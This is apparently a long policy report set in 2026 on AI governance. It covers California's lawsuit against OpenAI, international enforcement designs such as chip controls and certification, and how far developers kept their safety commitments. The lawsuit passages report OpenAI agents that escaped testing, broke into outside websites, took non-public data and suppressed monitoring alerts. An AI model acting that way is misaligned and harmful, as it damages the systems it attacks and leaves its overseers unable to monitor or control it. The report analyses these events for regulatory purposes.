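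OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Part of the dispute may be about speed, since 47 days is not long for a large company to search its records. But lack of time is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI redacted messages it had already sent to outsiders.

A lawsuit gives the state another way to get the information, so it depends less on what OpenAI chooses to hand over. In a civil case, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. Bonta's office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

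#### The legal grounds

One of the state's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public when it described its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure. It also alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. According to IBTimes UK, these systems included Australian government websites, from which the agents took non-public data in June.

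To prove deception under this law, the Attorney General has to show that the statements were likely to deceive people, not that anyone relied on them and lost money. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report on the complaint, says the state alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. The claim could give some force to promises that SB 53 doesn't make binding, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise may have misled people by making it.

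The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a whole community. The state argues that the danger of OpenAI's testing outweighs its social value. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In California, three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes settled a nuisance case for $305 million in 2019, after an appeals court largely upheld the ruling against them. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought nuisance law shouldn't regulate the sale of lawful products.

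California's claim against OpenAI is in one respect more traditional than either, because it concerns what the company did on its own systems. That is closer to a factory whose boiler endangers the neighbours than to a dangerous product in somebody's home. But the state will have to show a continuing danger, since the attack ended in July. It could use the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted as evidence that the attack wasn't an isolated accident.

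The state seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. These orders matter more than the penalties, which are small under this law. If the court ordered OpenAI to build secure test environments, it could enforce that order for years, and OpenAI could face contempt proceedings if it disobeyed.

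#### Why the state didn't sue under SB 53

The complaint's caption lists the Unfair Competition Law and the civil code's section on nuisance as the laws behind the suit, but not SB 53. The state also asks for the Unfair Competition Law's penalties instead of SB 53's much larger ones. SB 53 evidently isn't the basis of the case, though the state could still use a breach of it as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

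There are good reasons for this. State officials had already said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report. SB 53's own ban on misleading statements is narrower and has a good-faith exemption. And a penalty under SB 53 wouldn't stop unsafe testing, but an injunction could.

The choice suggests that in the first big case, California's old general laws were more useful than SB 53, which the state wrote for frontier developers. SB 53 may still have helped by leading OpenAI to put more in writing, and the state could add a claim under it after seeing OpenAI's records.

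The state may also have had a simpler SB 53 case available. In September, The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, alleged that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, the breach would be easy to prove, and a small case like that would have been a natural early step on an enforcement pyramid. But accounts of the suit describe claims about unsafe testing and misleading statements instead.

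#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI objects that California has singled it out. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into other systems. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. But common practices can still be unsafe, and NPR reported that OpenAI has also admitted it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

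No court has tested any of the state's allegations. According to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November without reporting any progress in the case.

### Many investigators, one company

OpenAI also faces investigators from other governments, each with its own powers. Alabama's Attorney General, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena in August. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), already accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". A company accused of this when an investigation is announced has little reason to think that cooperating will improve the outcome.

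A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announced. Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware. That request starts near the top of the enforcement pyramid, since an injunction would work much like suspending a licence.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026). The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive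 practice. It instead has a short enforcement pyramid, in which it first obtains an order against the company and can then seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

Having many investigators makes it harder for a company to escape notice, and a lenient investigator can't protect it from the others. But the pyramid depends on a regulator being able to reward cooperation by moving back down, and no investigator can promise that on behalf of the others. If OpenAI gave California a full list of its incidents and California agreed not to seek penalties, the agreement wouldn't bind Alabama or Florida. In US aviation, by contrast, the FAA both promises pilots leniency and controls the punishment.

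### What the next company will do

The suit against OpenAI shows other companies that their disclosures can be used against them. The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own admissions, including the number of incidents it reported to the state and its October disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. It also cites a research report that OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press. Another company's lawyers may conclude that it should count its incidents less carefully and publish less research on what goes wrong.

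Developers could also draw the opposite lesson. The state complains at length about what OpenAI withheld, and a company that had answered fully might have faced a narrower suit, or none. Which lesson developers draw depends on whether the authorities visibly treat companies that answer fully better than those that withhold information. The authorities have had little chance to show this so far, because OpenAI is the only frontier developer California has taken to court over such incidents.

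A regulator can encourage companies to report incidents by reducing the penalty for those that report or increasing it for those that conceal. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million, that exposure by someone else would cost it $60 million, and that the company puts the chance of exposure at 25%. Silence costs $15 million on average, so the company stays silent. Reporting would become cheaper than silence if the regulator waived enough of the penalty to cut the cost of reporting to $10 million. It would also become cheaper if the regulator added a $40 million penalty for concealment, which would raise the average cost of silence to $25 million.

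The waiver also makes the original breach cheaper, since the company could now lose only $10 million. The concealment penalty doesn't weaken deterrence like this, but it works only if the regulator can prove that the company knew about the incident. The EU already has a version of this penalty, since the Commission can fine companies for misleading answers. In California, Bonta apparently had to include OpenAI's alleged evasions in a larger suit over its testing.

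A regulator's choice of which incidents to punish also affects whether companies report them. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the attack itself secret by staying silent. Suing over it therefore does little to discourage other companies from reporting incidents that nobody else has noticed. Seeking a separate penalty for each incident that only OpenAI could have revealed would discourage reporting much more, because the company with the most thorough records would face the largest penalties.

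California could limit the damage by seeking penalties mainly for the attack and for anything it can prove OpenAI hid. It would use the other incidents only to show the court which safeguards are missing. OpenAI would still have to pay for those safeguards, but its rivals would have less reason to stop looking for incidents of their own.

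## Compliance through governments, market access and chip supply

California can take OpenAI to court because the company operates there. It has much less power over a developer in China, even if that developer's models could do as much damage in California. The usual way to reach foreign companies is an international agreement, in which governments accept a common rule and each imposes it on its own companies.

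### Where the chain breaks

Compliance can fail at the government level, before any company has decided whether to obey. Under the limits on oil discharges from tankers, for example, the government of the country where a ship was registered often had little interest in prosecuting violations.

Some governments don't act even when they say they will. The British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of frontier AI, but it had not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reviewed the country's record. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. The delay did not break a treaty, but a treaty would have depended on the same parliamentary timetable.

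Other governments lack the means to examine a frontier model. Most small or poor countries could not hire enough specialists, and a developer might move itself or its data centres to one of them for that reason.

A government may also protect its own companies because they bring in money or military advantage. It could, for example, classify a developer's riskiest work as defence to put it outside the rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that civilian AI laws often exempt defence and national security, and that the rules for those fields are often unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether any exist.

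### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a regime that puts pressure on governments through trade. It would work in four steps:

1. A group of states founds an International AI Organization and agrees on minimum safety standards.
2. Each member passes laws that meet the standards and gives a national regulator the job of applying them to companies.
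3. The organization examines each member's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the members that pass.
4. Members refuse to import products if AI from an uncertified state went into making them. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to that state.

The standards could require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. The model threshold, which the proposal gives only as an example, is a hundredth of the one in the American state laws.

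National regulators would inspect the companies, so international staff wouldn't need to see how a leading laboratory trains its models. This is meant to reassure states that fear espionage. A state without its own experts could ask the international organization to do the monitoring, but would still have to impose the penalties itself.

International punishment often fails because it harms the state that imposes it while every other state benefits, so each waits for another to act. Trager and colleagues would therefore make imposing the trade bans a condition of certification. A member that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its own law and risk losing its certificate. They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties have mostly failed to achieve their aims and that those with trade or finance provisions did better. Selection may explain part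 of that difference, since states may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

Whether a state gains by staying out of the regime depends on how much of its exports members buy. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of AI products a year and expects lax rules to be worth an extra $3 billion to its developers. If members buy 20% of those exports, exclusion from their markets costs it $2 billion, so it stays out, but if they buy 60%, exclusion costs $6 billion, so it joins. When a member leaves, the others lose less by leaving too, and Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of one key market could start a cascade.

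The regime would be hard to sustain if the United States stayed outside it, because members would have to ban the American models that their own businesses use every day. They might well decide that the ban hurt them more than it hurt the Americans. The ban would also be hard to enforce. For example, an inspector can't tell by looking at a car whether the engineer who designed it used an uncertified model.

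### How aviation checks on governments

The proposal borrows heavily from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits whether each state can oversee its airlines, airports and aircraft. If ICAO finds a serious weakness, it can declare a "significant safety concern", but it doesn't ground airlines.

Individual states can enforce international aviation standards by restricting access to their markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country doesn't. It assesses the country's regulator, not each airline, so a careful airline from a badly supervised country can lose its access too. That gives the airline a reason to lobby its own government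 for better supervision.

States that can't meet the standards also get help, which can strengthen a weak regulator in a way that penalties alone would not. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, it sent its own staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train local officials, and other countries donated courses. ICAO later reported that Kyrgyzstan had resolved the safety concern.

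States can also act within days when they have to. In 2015, after a charter flight from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in the Sinai, Britain stopped all flights to and from the resort's airport without waiting for an international decision.

Aviation enforcement relies on airliners having to land where officials can turn them away, but an AI model running in a foreign data centre can serve customers anywhere with an internet connection. Governments also agree much more about preventing plane crashes than about how fast to develop AI.

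### Access to chips as a condition

Chips are physical, expensive and made by very few firms, so several proposals use them as the point of control. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls goods that could be used in weapons, and each of these goods has between six and 59 manufacturers.

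Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would trace who owned it and inspect random samples. Later chips might have built-in features that help with these checks. Auditors could also send a small cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, and the test would not show the auditor what the chip is computing.

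The plan assumes that the best models will continue to need enormous numbers of the newest chips. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less effective if better algorithms reduced that need, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

#### The American rule of November 2026

The United States already restricts chip exports, but companies get around the rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers.

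In November, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, issued a rule against this practice. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if the data centre later takes on such a customer.

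The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model in California, but only about six weeks to perform 10²⁴. The rule therefore applies to customers well below the frontier.

Much of the checking falls on private firms, as it did with tankers. Data centres must find out who owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to share what it knows, its supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to the law firm Katten's guide, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers therefore no longer benefit from not asking. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with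 import restrictions. Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill that would have given it authority to regulate this, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the government, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that Commerce issued. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticized Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a chip customer with ties to an executive whom the government is investigating for possible smuggling. Enforcement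 can fail if the department with the power to enforce a rule is less committed to it than the rest of the government.

The American rule also differs from Belfield's proposal because it bases access on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. American developers therefore have access and Chinese developers don't, whether or not they accept inspections. The rule may slow a rival, but it gives China no reason to regulate its developers differently.

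Using chip supply as leverage gives China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build alternatives, though he thought they were probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If they catch up, the United States will no longer be able to offer chips in exchange for oversight.

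### An inspectorate on the nuclear model

In Belfield's plan, the agency that certifies states would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Belfield would build it gradually. National AI safety institutes would first test models and pool their methods, and governments would then agree on safeguards at summits. Later, the agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres.

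When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the state to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to act. In Iran's case, this process took more than four years. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors visited the following February, and by November 2003 the IAEA had reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for about 18 years. The agency's board formally found noncompliance only in September 2005 and reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, in Resolution 1737.

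The response came four years and four months after the first public exposure, which is longer than the time between the release of ChatGPT and December 2026. Some of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended enrichment for much of that time. But Iran resumed enrichment before it faced any sanctions. The first public warning also came from outside the inspection system, because inspectors mostly looked where Iran had told them to look.

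An AI agency might have an even harder time. Trager and colleagues note that the five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, share an interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons, whereas their interests in AI diverge. States are also believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets, and a leading AI power would expect foreign inspectors in its laboratories to do the same. An automatic chip ban would at least take effect without waiting for a Security Council vote.

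| Design | Who checks | Who sanctions | What a defecting state gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | An international body checks governments, which check companies | States that import AI products or export chips | Faster and cheaper development for its companies | Sales to members, and possibly chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | An international agency, with a chip registry and audits | States that export chips | Freedom from oversight while its existing chips remain useful | Newer chips |
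| Inspectorate without a chip ban | International inspectors | Other states, if they can agree | Years of unrestricted work before a response | Sanctions, at an uncertain date |

### Washington against the states

Most frontier developers are American, so an international regime would need the US government to bind them. The government has so far put more effort into stopping individual states from doing so. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. None of these measures is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that only Congress could override state law in this way (Broadband Breakfast,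 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Legal pressure can change a law without a court victory. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on giving notice. EPIC said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but other legislatures will have noticed them.

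A new Justice Department task force has since absorbed the one set up to fight state laws. It will coordinate the department's civil and criminal AI cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that one of the officials in charge said the department would also press companies to maintain internal safeguards, so federal policy isn't simply to leave companies alone.

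Proposals in Congress have shifted towards leaving states more room to regulate AI developers. A bipartisan House draft in June would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The FRONTIER Act, the bill for a national standard introduced in July, is narrower and would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. It would then be hard to decide which laws are stricter when one state requires faster reports and another requires better audits.

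Until Congress acts, the voluntary White House Accord is the only nationwide instrument specific to frontier developers. Officials described it as a "statement of principles", according to CBS News.

### Diplomacy in 2026

Calls for an international body grew after the summer's incidents. In September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and Turkey, asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The same day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

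The EU renewed its push for a global pact in November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. It hopes that a weakened Trump will find agreement harder to refuse, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the UN, but has no agreed text. The new Congress can pass domestic laws, but it can't negotiate a pact if the president opposes one.

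Canada's proposal is more specific. Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a Technology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. The new board would test models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the board urgent but wouldn't say whether it would definitely be created (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). If the board could only make recommendations, it would depend on developers to grant access and on governments to act on bad results. Britain's AI Security Institute already depends on developers for access.

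#### The United States and China

Talks between the US and China on AI have been few and difficult. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the meeting, told the paper that China tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

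In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their official texts match closely, except that Washington uses the term "super intelligence" where Beijing uses AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com). They planned to share testing methods and set up direct alerts in November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

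The channel depends on what each government knows about its own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require major developers to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. The United States has no federal requirement to report such incidents, and California officials concluded that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below their state's reporting threshold. The US government might therefore learn of the next attack from the victim or the Chinese government rather than from the developer.

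After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither side could easily check whether the other was complying, because it is hard to distinguish a human who makes the decision from one who approves whatever the AI recommends.

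| Initiative | Position in early December 2026 | Means of checking compliance |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Outside auditors, with no legal power behind them |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in principle | None announced; it relies on what each side reports |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Spoken, not written | None |
| EU push for a global pact | No agreed text | None yet |
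| UN statement by 20 countries | A request to explore an institution | "Verification" is a stated aim, without a method |
| Technology Stability Board | Not launched | Tests before release, if developers grant access |

### Many national rules or one treaty

Events in 2026 mostly support the view that dispersed national rules work better than a single treaty. The EU can demand a developer's documents and restrict its model, California can sue, and the United States can cut off a data centre's chips. No diplomatic initiative of that year gives anyone a comparable power. The opposing argument, from Trager and colleagues, is that regulating country by country will leave some places with inadequate rules and others with incompatible ones.

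A treaty also tends to require only what its least willing major party will accept, as Downs and colleagues would expect. The EU's duties are stricter than any the Trump administration is likely to agree to. Separate laws let governments try different approaches and copy what works, and if one government withdraws, the others' laws stay in force. A strict rule in a large market can also spread without a treaty. After the EU adopted its data protection law, companies such as Apple and Google adapted to it to keep their European customers, and Trager and colleagues themselves cite its influence on privacy policies and regulation in at least 120 countries.

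Small markets don't have that influence. Ritchie and colleagues observe that even Britain lacks the United States' direct leverage over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. In practice, dispersed regulation would mean that these three write the rules and other countries have to accept them.

National rules are weakest against the race between countries. A government that makes its developers slow down can't inspect their foreign rivals, and the threat of losing European customers means little to a company that keeps its best model for internal use. Tanker owners accepted expensive equipment partly because they could see their competitors paying for it too. National laws look like the better choice for now for duties such as publishing a framework, securing model weights or reporting incidents, because each duty is useful even if other countries do nothing.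 An agreement to pause or limit training would need common rules and foreign inspectors, because a country that cheated could gain a lead over those that complied.

Under jurisdictional certification, national governments would still make and enforce their own laws, but they would have to meet a shared minimum standard or face trade restrictions. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the regime and let the trade restrictions draw in others. The EU already has the law and the market to help start it, but it would have to be willing to turn away American models.

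## How far developers have kept their commitments

Frontier developers made public safety promises before any law required them to. Researchers have scored several sets of these promises, and in 2026 they also began to count the documents that new laws require. Most of this work measures what companies have published, which can differ from what they have done.

### The White House promises of 2023

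In 2023, the Biden administration got 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments. Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), protect model weights and report publicly on what their models can do. These commitments are separate from the White House Accord of September 2026.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

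Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

Companies scored highest on watermarks and other ways of labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. But half of them got full marks by default because they had no models that produced sound or images. The other half still averaged 84%.

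The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, and the difference is whether Palantir scored zero or 100%. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero on security, the same as a company that doesn't protect them, so a low score doesn't show that security was poor. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and a detailed account of how they protect their weights could help a thief. Some signatories also do little model development, so they may have had few weights to protect.

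The scoring was generous on other indicators. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment didn't specify what would be enough.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework had to state the level at which a risk would be intolerable, and the details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

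Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. The Midas Project found that most of the original 16 signatories had failed to keep some part of the promise when the deadline arrived, according to a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing. They included Mistral and, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), all three Chinese signatories.

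*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted 12 developers with frameworks in September 2026, more than a year and a half after the deadline. Compliance with the simplest part of the promise had therefore stalled at 60%.

It is much harder to check whether developers would keep their promises to hold back a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

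Zhu measured such changes more systematically by tracing 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' frameworks, and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions omitted or only partly described 64% of the important changes. The 75% figure may be somewhat too high, because an AI model did most of the initial coding and Zhu counted changes that were stricter in one way and looser in another as weakenings. Even so, a tracker that only checks whether a framework exists would record full compliance throughout.

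### Documents that the new laws require

No one seems to have published a count of how many developers have met each of SB 53's duties. Developers have probably complied best with the duty to publish a framework. Anthropic published its framework before the law took effect, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or expanded theirs as American and European deadlines approached. There is less evidence about the reports due with each new model, though The Midas Project has alleged that OpenAI left out risk assessments.

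Existing compliance datasets can't fill this gap. For example, one entry in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) labels Mistral's model documentation from 2023 and 2024 as a violation of SB 53. California hadn't passed that law then, and the passage Mistral supposedly violated is a legislative finding, which imposes no requirements.

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted documents by the time the law took effect or soon after. But *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes OpenAI's document as short and high-level, and Google's as similarly brief and vague. Google's single statement covers all of its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

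#### Training-data summaries in the EU

The EU's AI Act provides a better test because researchers looked for the same document before and after companies could be fined for not publishing it. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to use an official template to publish a summary of each newly released model's training data, but the Commission couldn't enforce this for the first year.

For months, the largest companies didn't comply. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models had all come out in the EU without a meaningful summary.

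Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched again for public summaries of training content in January 2026 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the open project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. They also found a Microsoft document that resembled the template but didn't claim to follow it. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

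They then scored the five documents on 242 questions, giving more weight to the important ones. The Swiss summary scored 93% for transparency and the Microsoft document 33%. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* shows that the group had found many more summaries by the day enforcement began. Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI had all published summaries by then, though the group had trouble finding them. A company that has published a summary for one model may still lack summaries for others. The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra among the models whose summaries the group couldn't find.

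If the 39 and the 20 count the same kind of thing, about two-thirds of the required summaries existed. The true share is probably lower, because later that month the Commission wrote to more than 30 firms that had no summaries.

The increase fits the enforcement school's view that companies comply when somebody can punish them. Lack of capacity does not explain the earlier delay well, since small non-profit projects published summaries before some of the world's richest companies did. But the small projects may have had less to hide, and Bria trained its model only on licensed data.

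The threat of fines probably explains some of the increase, because by January the big companies had already had the template for six months. Other factors could also explain part of it. The managerial school could answer that companies needed time to understand a new duty. Google and OpenAI said in January that they were still working out the requirements, according to press coverage that Blankvoort and colleagues cite. Developers also released more models between January and August, and the researchers may have become better at finding summaries.

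### What the safety indices measure

The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 combines many practices into one grade for each company. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall grade on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The evidence ran to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face.

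| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The grades were lowest for plans to manage extreme risks from future AI, where six of the nine companies failed. Since the winter 2025 edition, Meta has improved, while OpenAI and xAI have got worse. According to Zhu, scores on another index, which measures how open developers are about their models, also fell after initially improving.

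These grades reflect experts' opinions of a company's practices, so a company can fail without breaking a promise. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, which no rule requires. Mistral came last even though it signed both the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments.

The institute also can't verify what companies tell it. It describes Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented because Anthropic said so in the survey. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. SB 53 already required OpenAI to report some of them, so the answer presumably referred to the company's own policies.

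### Whether clear and public promises do better

Promises should be easier to enforce when they name who must act, set a deadline and result in something the public can see. The table compares several promises on the features that vary. All of them apply to each company individually, so comparing them can't show whether naming the responsible party helps.

| Promise or duty | Clear wording | Deadline | Public product | Kept, as far as outsiders can see |
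|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do (White House) | Yes | No | Yes | 16 of 16 companies |
| Report safety evaluations (White House) | Yes | No | Yes | 5 of 16 |
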